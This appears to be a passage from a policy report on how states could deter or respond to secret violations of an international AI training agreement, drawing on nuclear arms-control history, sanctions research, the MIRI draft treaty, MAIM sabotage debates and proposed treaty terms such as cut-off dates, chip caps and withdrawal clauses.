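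India and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their 1998 nuclear tests broke no promise under it. A state that cheated on an AI agreement would have deceived its partners, who might stay angry for longer. India had also tested a device in 1974, so the 1998 tests revealed less than a surprise AI model might. Even so, a legislature that can pass an automatic penalty can also repeal it, and will face pressure to do so once the target can no longer undo the violation.

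### Threats that work before a programme starts

Cases like India and Pakistan make sanctions look less effective than they are, because when the threat of sanctions deters a state, none are imposed. Political scientist Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting one.

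*Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, reports that nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. In 1976 the United States began making its military and economic support conditional on forgoing nuclear weapons. States that depended more on that support were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan held back even though they had already started programmes. In a roundtable on Miller's book for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald called the evidence for the role of sanctions convincing.

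But states that depended on the United States often had American protection too, so they had less need for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in the same years, so the threat of sanctions probably doesn't explain the whole decline. It still makes sense that the threat would work better before a programme starts, since a government that hasn't started can avoid the penalty without giving anything up, while one with a programme under way has usually allowed for the penalty and decided to go ahead.

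Miller's later work suggests that permitting some uses of a technology can strengthen the threat of sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that states with nuclear power stations are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, partly because the stations attract monitoring and make their owners more vulnerable to sanctions. A country that ran much of its economy on imported AI chips would be vulnerable in a similar way. The MIRI draft would let such a country keep using its chips under supervision, so it would have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

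This mechanism is weakest against the states most able to cheat. China makes its own AI chips and refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, weapons and electronics. When the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China restricted exports of several of these metals, and the two governments agreed to a truce within six weeks. The metals weren't the only reason for the truce, but a violator with similar leverage could hurt the countries sanctioning it enough that they lift the sanctions early. The United States would be even harder to punish, since many of the countries that might sanction it rely on its chip designs, currency or military.

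Being an important supplier doesn't always protect a state. Taiwan makes advanced processors, but an American threat would still strongly influence it because it relies on American protection. Suppliers also lose leverage as their customers find alternatives, and sanctions give those customers a reason to look. So the threat of sanctions could probably keep many middle powers from starting a covert project, but deterring the United States and China would require a different threat.

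### Leaving a violator something to lose

Other states have to decide how to spread penalties over the stages of a violation, up to the largest penalty they would really impose. The term "marginal deterrence" comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). Stigler points out that if a thief would lose a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, if the penalty for starting a prohibited run is as large as the penalty for finishing one, a state caught halfway does better to finish.

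Suppose inspectors discover a run and demand that it stop. The state suffers a penalty *A* if it stops and a larger penalty *B* if it refuses. Refusing gives it a chance *r* of finishing before anyone can prevent it, and a finished model is worth *G*. Stopping is the better choice only if

*B* − *A* ≥ *r* × *G*.

If the two penalties are equal, the left side is zero, and the state should carry on however slim its chances are. Suppose instead that *G* is 10 and that the most the others would ever impose is 8. These invented chances of finishing then put a ceiling on the penalty for stopping:

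| What inspectors discover | Chance of finishing anyway | Highest penalty at which stopping is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips, no run yet | 10% | 7 |
| A run halfway through | 40% | 4 |
| A run almost finished | 90% | None; the others would have to pay the state 1 |

Halving the penalty for a state that stops when caught halfway leaves that state no better off than a flat penalty would. Under a flat penalty of 8, it would carry on with a 40% chance of gaining 10, so it would lose 4 on average. If it stops and receives a penalty of 4, it loses the same amount, and other states don't have to live with a forbidden model.

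Near the end of a run, no penalty for stopping is low enough to persuade a state to stop. The parties could offer a reward, as the United States did in its 1994 deal with North Korea, but a reward for stopping late would encourage states to get that far. A better option would be to reduce the state's chance of finishing after discovery. If the parties could cut the power quickly enough to lower that chance from 90% to 30%, the state would stop and accept a penalty of up to 5.

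The penalties also have to rise from stage to stage, because a state that nobody has caught yet is always deciding whether to take the next step. If hiding chips cost as much as training on them, it might as well train. A schedule that meets both conditions, assuming the parties can cut the power quickly, might look like this:

| Stage | Penalty | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Surrender of those chips and as many declared ones, extra inspections | 2 |
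| Run under way | Surrender of more declared chips, short sanctions | 3 |
| Run almost finished | The same, with longer sanctions | 4 |
| Model finished | Loss of most large data centres, sanctions for years | 6 |
| Refusal to stop, or use of the model to build a stronger one | Destruction of chips and chip factories, sanctions with no end date | 8 |

Holding back some penalties to use against a state after it has finished a model weakens the deterrent against finishing one. With a penalty of 8 for a finished model and 3 for an interrupted run, a 12-month run is worth attempting only if discovery takes more than 54 months on average. Lowering the penalty for a finished model to 6 reduces that threshold to 21 months. How much to hold back depends on whether the model itself is worse than what its owner might do with it next. A large reserve makes sense if the main danger is a model that speeds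 up AI research.

The early penalties are also the most credible. Seizing undeclared chips makes the enforcers safer, so they would want to do it even if nobody else were watching. Destroying the chips that run a finished model also removes much of the model's value, but it risks a war. Sanctions on a state that already has its model only punish it, so the 1998 pattern is most likely to recur there.

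A violator also needs to believe that stopping will bring relief. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make relief from nuclear sanctions prompt and meaningful, for instance by offering export credits, and stop withholding it over unrelated disputes. Since inspectors can't verify that a state has deleted a model, relief under an AI agreement would have to depend on things they can check, such as how many chips the state has surrendered and whether its researchers have given interviews.

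### The steps in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft includes many of these measures. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation. The other party must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. The Executive Council can then order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

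Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort, normally to follow trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They require a state that uses force to publish its conditions for stopping, and to stop once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. These rules give a violator a reason to give in, as marginal deterrence requires.

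The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, so the draft lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions by itself, which the Council reviews afterwards. That makes some response more likely but also less predictable, because each government judges the evidence for itself. The parties promise not to retaliate against proportionate actions, but a state whose data centres have just been destroyed seems the least likely to keep that promise.

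The draft's presumption that unauthorised training beyond the limits aims at superintelligence also makes it harder to scale penalties to the size of the breach. A state could be attacked for a run slightly over the limit as well as for one a thousand times larger. The requirement that force be "necessary and proportionate" lets rivals treat the two differently, but a violator couldn't be sure that they would. Specifying milder penalties for smaller breaches would probably help, but it might encourage some of those breaches.

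### Tripwires

The Western garrisons in West Berlin were a tripwire. They couldn't have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American, British and French soldiers, and their governments could then hardly have stayed out of the war. Altman cites Berlin as a precedent but warns that a tripwire can provoke the other side, that troops from a weaker ally may not deter it, and that deploying American troops may not be worth the risk.

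States have recently preferred to seize places with no garrison, but this doesn't prove that garrisons deter. As Colas (2022) explains in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, states tend to station troops where the land is valuable, so the places without troops may be ones nobody much wants to defend.

Resident inspectors are the nearest AI equivalent already in the proposals. A state that wanted to misuse a declared data centre would have to deceive or expel them, and an expulsion would be hard to miss. But it wouldn't necessarily lead to a response. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, and nobody attacked. Having its inspectors expelled mostly embarrasses a government, which puts it under far less pressure to fight than the deaths of its soldiers would, so inspectors would serve more to warn other states of a violation than to commit them to respond.

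Hardware could make the response much more certain. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to discourage withdrawal that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several governments. With the locks, a violator's chips would stop working if its rivals did nothing, so enforcement would not depend on governments being willing to act, as it does with sanctions.

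Few governments would willingly give a rival the power to switch off computers that their economy relied on. The rival might use it during an unrelated crisis, or a hacker might gain control of it. Neither device would affect chips that a state had made or smuggled without one, so making declared data centres harder to misuse would push violators towards hidden ones.

Tripwires also leave room for actions that a rule does not clearly prohibit. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, finds that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. A training agreement would also have grey areas, including chips that a military says it uses for something other than training, and a lock that responds to clear violations would do little about them.

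### Sabotage before the run finishes

Colas notes that a vigorous response during a land grab is often enough to defeat it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rely on a similar idea. They expect that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner control of superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The responses would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, attacks on data centres and, eventually, wider hostilities.

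The proposal doesn't depend on a treaty, although the hope is that it will lead to one. Its advantage here is that other states respond before the training is complete. To be deterred, a state only has to believe that others will try to stop it from finishing, not that they will punish it for years over something they can't undo.

But sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either.

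*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises what amounts to Stigler's problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, and if it defies the threat, the worst that sabotage can do is destroy that same programme. The penalties for stopping and for refusing are then about equal, so the state might as well carry on.

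Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow its research, and its defiance would warn everyone about its intentions. They also doubt that many governments would persist under escalating attacks. Escalation restores the gap between the two penalties, but only by threatening things other than the AI project. MIRI regards such threats as considerably more dangerous than sabotage of the project alone.

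Rivals would also have to know what to attack and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. Officials might assume that a large purchase of chips was for a superintelligence project when it was for an ordinary cloud service, and launch an attack. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised Washington in January 2025. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also argues that great powers would probably not recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. Attacks on states that had done nothing wrong were also common in the game-theoretic model of secret arming.

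Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but think the race towards superintelligence creates it with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other transparency measures to reduce the danger. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to get good information by making a threat, but would need good information to make the threat. Ordinary spying could provide some initial information. Barnett and Scher think the standoff is stable only if states can see one another's projects well and sabotage them easily. They think both conditions probably hold while training needs thousands of advanced chips, but might not last.

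The threshold for responding is open to dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests responding when a rival hands AI research over to large numbers of AI systems working without people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a rival could approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken the grid down. Altman's count of land grabs is a reason to worry more about vague thresholds, since they seem to attract the small, deniable moves that a cautious violator would start with.

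Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that attacking an American data centre was riskier than letting the project continue, and its threat of sabotage would fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect attitudes to change once governments grasp what superintelligence could do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers escalation a serious cost of deterrence by sabotage but notes that an unrestrained race would also risk escalation. It also argues that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, which leaves a danger from any actor that hasn't understood the threat.

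The most important objection for secret runs is that a state that expects any visible project to be sabotaged has strong reason to hurry, conceal the project, protect it and spread false information about its progress. Its rival, seeing less, may attack earlier, and each side may come to feel that it has to move first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that protecting them would be slow and laborious and make a project less competitive, and that states should avoid protecting them heavily enough to look like a drastic escalation. They also say that most forecasts put the automated phase before superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond.

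That reply is stronger for a race between huge, known projects than for an agreement that someone has already decided to break. A covert project might use far fewer chips, at sites chosen to be hard to see. The threat of an attack would deter its owner only in proportion to the chance of discovery, and an owner who thought inspectors were close would want to finish before they arrived.

A treaty would ease several of these difficulties. It would replace a vague threshold with a number, put inspectors in the large data centres, and give an attack some legal justification. It would also let the parties respond earlier. MIRI recommends setting the threshold at concentrations of chips or at chip factories instead of at automated research. The parties would then confront a state over hardware, while it had little to lose by backing down.

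RAND researchers have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making the United States resilient enough that a rival who reached AGI first would gain less from it. Smaller penalties would then be enough. If better-protected weapons, networks and power grids halved the value of a forbidden model from 10 to 5, the penalty for refusing would have to exceed the penalty for stopping by only 2, instead of 4, to make a state caught halfway stop. The parties could also build these defences without first catching a violator, although nobody knows how well they would work against a model much stronger than the ones used to test them.

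## Which treaty terms would make finishing first worth less?

Governments would start to react to an AI agreement long before it bound them. If they expected it to forbid new models but accept existing ones, the months of negotiation would be their last chance to train legally. The agreement's cut-off date would determine which models it accepted. A date in the future would encourage governments to hurry, since a year of talks leaves room for three runs of 100 days each, and every model finished in time would be legal. If the date had already passed, a model finished during the talks would count as new, and its owner would have no right to keep it.

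The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A government that rushed to test a bomb while diplomats were finishing the text would not have gained that status. India, which first tested in 1974, has never received it. The cutoff date was easy to agree on because the five states that qualified had all tested by 1964 and no other state had tested since.

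The nuclear test ban of 1996 let states keep testing until they signed. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that it would carry out a final series of tests and then join the ban. France tested six times between September 1995 and January 1996, and faced protests and boycotts of its wine. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, the last time less than two months before the treaty opened for signature. China had already been testing for decades, so the approaching ban explains the French series better than the Chinese one. Both countries signed on the first day, with data from tests that the treaty would have banned.

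Forestry provides more systematic evidence. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, 2003) uses data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. American law forbids damaging an endangered species' habitat, and red-cockaded woodpeckers nest in old pines, so an owner whose trees grew old enough to attract the birds could lose the right to cut them. Owners of plots near the woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Governments have more to consider than landowners, including how rivals will react, but they would have the same kind of reason to hurry.

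A cut-off date before signature would be harder to apply to AI than to bombs. If an agreement signed in 2027 accepted only models finished before 2026, it would outlaw Kimi K3, which has been publicly available to download since July 2026 and can't be withdrawn. A state could also claim that a secret model was older than it was. To prevent this, the parties could have developers register a cryptographic fingerprint of each existing model, a short code computed from the file, and treat every unregistered model as new. If governments came to expect cut-off dates two years before signature, some would start rushing to finish models two years earlier.

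### Freezing development during the talks

Negotiators could instead halt training on the day they announce the talks, as Plan A does, so that nobody has time to finish first. Governments sometimes make a tax rise effective from the day of the announcement for the same reason. But a halt preserves the lead of whoever is ahead that day, which gives that party less reason to reach an agreement.

A treaty also needs inspectors who can check for preparations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but they had no agreed way to check whether anyone was preparing to resume. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The halt was voluntary, and the United States had already declared itself free to resume, so the new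 tests broke no treaty. But the Soviet Union must have prepared much of the series during the talks.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Training a huge model in that interval would arguably breach this duty. An earlier draft would have applied the duty during negotiations too, but governments removed that part in 1968. A state can end the duty by making clear that it won't join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

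None of this would stop a government from hiding chips while it negotiated.

### How much of the prize has to go?

Once an agreement is in force, its terms can reduce the value of a forbidden model. In the earlier invented example, a state gains 10 from a finished model and suffers a penalty of 4 afterwards. It loses 3 if the others catch it earlier, and the project costs 1 either way. Keeping those penalties and changing only the value of the model gives these results:

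| Value of the finished model | Chance of finishing unseen must exceed | A 12-month run pays if discovery takes, on average, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 15 months |
| 8 | 57% | 21 months |
| 6 | 80% | 54 months |
| 5 | No chance is high enough | Never |

The parties therefore don't have to make the model worthless. They couldn't delete it, but three terms that each removed a fifth of its remaining value would reduce that value to about 5.1, which is almost low enough to deter a state that was certain to finish.

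### Data centres that a rival can switch off

Plan A's most drastic term would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about two ways this could work. Each country's new chips could need a regular code from the other country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before troops arrived.

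Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. The plan recommends both methods because some politicians distrust technical locks and others would object to putting data centres abroad.

A state that misused its declared data centres would then keep the finished weights but lose most of the chips to run them on. It would still have some chips, because each country would also hold a protected reserve matching its position before the deal. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson questions whether the threat would work quickly enough, since a violator might secretly disable the locks and then fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests banning the owner's armed forces from the host country and its surroundings.

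A third major power would complicate this further. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European violation, and couldn't stop one that China and Europe attempted together.

Davidson's main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects an attack in return. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation would protect the violator, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

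China would have a further reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would widen the American lead in compute. Under Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States holds 80% of the protected reserves and China holds 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 1.75 to 10, so the arrangement would probably restrain China more than the United States.

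Kokotajlo agrees that the economic damage would be huge and wants it to be, so that neither government destroys data centres over a tariff. A government would use this power only to prevent something it feared more than the damage. Kokotajlo concedes that if a violation worried other governments less than that, they might do nothing and hope for the best. A careful violator would therefore presumably try to look only moderately dangerous.

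Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it.

### A right to resume

The other parties could also remove a violator's lead by catching up. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention already gives them some room to do so, since a serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend a treaty. But they must normally wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. Even a shorter delay was harmful in Gan's model. An AI agreement should therefore specify who may resume training, on what evidence, and how soon.

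The London Naval Treaty of 1936 included a right of this kind. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed its members to exceed the limit if other countries did. Japan had left the naval treaties, and in 1938 it refused to say whether it was building anything larger. Britain, France and the United States responded by raising their limit to 45,000 tons.

Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, which entered service in December 1941. The first American battleship built to the new limit followed 14 months later. The treaty members had responded without abandoning limits, but Japan's secrecy led them to underestimate the ship. Governments that tried to match a secret AI model would also have to guess how capable it was.

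The right deters a violation only if a government would use it. In Gan's model, a country restarts if

(1 − *p*) × *control regained* > *extra cost* + (*p* − *w*) × *value of surviving*,

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe in a race and *w* is the risk if the country waits. In the main example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the country restarts. With the other numbers unchanged, it would stop being willing to restart if a race carried a risk of more than about 53%. Safety research during the pause could help keep the risk below that level, particularly if both countries had to do it.

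A right to resume also gives an excuse to a government that wants to leave the agreement without being blamed. It could accuse its rival on weak evidence and resume training the next day. Requiring a finding from an independent technical body would make this harder but also slow down a government with a legitimate complaint. A milder version of the right could let the other parties advance only as far as they think the violator has, as the naval powers tried to do.

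### Publishing the research

A secret lead is worth less if rivals know how the best models work. Plan A would make companies publish their research as they do it, including logs of activity in their research data centres. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, where a company could misbehave as soon as the auditors left. Rival companies would also be watching what is published, and they would have the expertise and motive to spot a violation.

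A post on Planned Obsolescence by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes full openness. Outsiders could see almost anything a company's own researchers could see and run any experiment those researchers could run. For a recent report on risks at AI companies that the researcher worked on, METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, and for months only a small group there could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. Full openness would avoid those delays, but it would also wipe out much of the companies' valuable intellectual property and a large part of the American lead over China, so the researcher expects governments to settle for less.

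The other drawback is that cheats can read the research too. Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead, because better methods would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Their draft leaves 16 H100e unmonitored today, but if methods improve threefold a year, as they assume, that limit would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

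In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed a compromise: American and Chinese researchers would work inside each other's laboratories but share what they learn only with people who have security clearance. Another replied that if those researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Restricting the method to people with clearance would prevent some misuse by others, but not by the two states most able to cheat.

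Openness makes finishing first less valuable, but it also makes finishing easier. It would probably help on balance if the best methods needed enormous numbers of chips, but do harm if they ran well on a small hidden cluster. Davidson suggests designing legal chips and software for each other, so that the software runs badly on other chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

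### Fewer chips

Capping the number of chips would work against a sudden breakout from declared data centres. It would also stop the response window in Gan's model from shrinking. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, a follower that cheated in the third year would still need at least 12 months to catch up.

Davidson, who leans towards limiting hardware first, points out that governments could add chips later if relying on better software proved too dangerous. Reversing a large build-up would be much harder, because governments would have to destroy valuable data centres that companies and voters relied on. One contributor to the discussion of Plan A, who also favours restricting chips, guesses that heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

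A drawback of capping chips is that they are useful for safety. A model that reasons in readable text may need more computation than one that reasons in internal codes no human can follow. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safe method that is ten times less efficient. With compute growing quickly, developers could make up that difference in a year or two, but under a cap they could not. Consumers and businesses would also go without the services that the missing chips could have provided.

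A cap on chips would also leave hidden projects stronger relative to legal ones. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have about 0.25% of the world's compute at the start of Plan A. If the total never grew, the project would keep that share for as long as its chips lasted. But once the American stock alone reached 5 billion H100e, the project would have only a ten-thousandth of that amount. Parties worried mainly about misuse of declared data centres should therefore favour a cap, while those more worried about secret ones have some reason to let legal compute grow.

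### Models that nobody may use or sell

An agreement could also forbid its members from using, selling or buying access to a model trained in violation of it, so that a state could not gain legal acceptance for the model simply by finishing it.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 1991. Denmark was building a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait connecting the Baltic to the North Sea, and Finland complained that it would block the passage of tall drilling rigs built in Finnish shipyards. Finland asked the court to halt the work until it decided the case. Denmark argued that even if Finland won, it should receive only money, because altering or removing the bridge would be too costly.

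The court let construction continue because the bridge would not block any ships before the end of 1994, and the court expected to rule by then. But it would not rule out that Denmark might have to modify or dismantle what it had built, so Denmark continued at its own risk. The two governments settled in 1992, Denmark paid Finland 90 million kroner, and the bridge is still there. Denmark kept the practical advantage of finishing, even though the order had denied it a legal one.

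A sales ban would do much more to deter a company, or a government that wanted to earn money from the model, than a government that wanted it for weapons design or AI research. The latter could use the results without revealing where they came from. Trade rules have supported other agreements. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned its members from importing controlled chemicals from non-members, which made staying out more costly.

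Inspectors enforcing a ban on use would need to know which models people were running, which could intrude on nearly everyone's privacy. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that it would cap services that guarantee to keep no record of customers' requests at 100,000 H100e worldwide, while up to 100 billion H100e could run services without that guarantee. If AI ran most of the economy, governments could learn a great deal about their citizens by monitoring how it was used. The plan's defenders replied that it would still work with far more private use. But more private use would also give people more places to run a forbidden model unnoticed.

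### Would great powers agree to this?

Several of these terms require governments to make themselves more vulnerable, and critics doubt that this would keep the peace. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy are more like hostages. In a crisis or after a false alarm, each government might strike first or seize the other's sites for fear of losing its own. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, an essay on LessWrong, instead proposes making AI systems harder to disable.

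A country has less reason to strike first if the other side can always respond in kind, because the attacker would lose its own data centres too. But the damage might be uneven. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines China deciding that its economy depended less on chips than America's did, and destroying both countries' chips to gain an advantage. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would do the same on impulse. The critic argues that giving a rival control of one's economy is a definite danger, while the risk of losing to a future superintelligence is uncertain.

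Inspections can also make a state less secure, even if nobody installs a switch. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it helps an enemy attack, and that often no arrangement does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 war. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used United Nations inspection teams as cover for spying, which suggests that Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspections besides hiding weapons.

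This argument applies strongly to AI. An inspector who learns what a data centre is doing may also learn where its power comes from, how its guards work, and which military programs use it. Plan A's switches and foreign sites go further, since they are meant to help a rival destroy the chips. Equipment that reported only whether a forbidden run was under way would reduce the problem, but both governments would have to trust it.

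Friedman also thinks Plan A's concessions to China would make it unacceptable in Washington, because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion adds that China, which already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, may not think it needs a deal to protect it from an American lead of about eight months. A supporter of the plan answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up. This is reasonable, but both governments would have to want a deal at the same time.

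The same critic points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments, other than threatening to destroy data centres. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, which American officials consider dangerous, and the two presidents argue until they agree to ban it. Governments would probably want a better procedure before they accepted the switches. The plan's side replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

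Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections, and concessions that either side could reverse. Governments might accept these terms more readily, but the terms would do less to reduce the value of a forbidden model. A right to resume and a clear cut-off date seem the easiest of the stronger terms to add, since neither requires a country to give a rival power over its economy.

### Leaving openly

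A state that no longer wants to obey an agreement may be able to withdraw instead of cheating. Other governments would then at least know that they had to respond. Treaties usually require notice, and the length varies widely:

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
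| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Proposal only |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Proposal only |

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly starts to catch up. Members would then need to be free to respond before its data centre was ready. If no outside country could catch up like this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

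An easy exit may do little by itself to discourage cheating. In Gan's game, a country that withdraws gets the race payoff of 1.0, while one that cheats gets 1.0 if the others discover it in time and 3.2 if they don't. Cheating is therefore at least as good as leaving, however easy it is to leave. To make withdrawal more attractive, the others would have to penalize the cheats they catch. If they detected 80% of violations in time, a penalty of just over 0.55 would be enough. If they detected only half, it would have to exceed 2.2.

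The same reasoning suggests treating a state that leaves openly better than one that cheats. The MIRI draft makes this difficult, because a departing state could also lose its capacity to build superintelligence. This makes sense for the other parties, since a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if its owner had given proper notice. They could soften the rule by buying the chips of a state that leaves and confiscating those of one that cheats.

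A notice period also gives the departing state time to prepare. A four-month notice period is longer than a 100-day training run, so a state could announce its withdrawal, start a prohibited run the same day, and finish before the notice expired. Inspectors would need more access during those months and might have to seal the largest clusters. A notice period can also give little warning. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and then claimed in January 2003 that only one day of notice remained.

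States can also stop complying without leaving. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten notes. An expiry date is a future cut-off, and it can bring back the rush that a past cut-off was supposed to prevent. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

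A withdrawal clause should also prevent a state from legalising a secret model by leaving the treaty after training it. In 2009 the United Nations Security Council affirmed that states remain responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before withdrawing. An AI agreement could apply the same rule, so that a model that a member trained in secret would stay prohibited after that member left.
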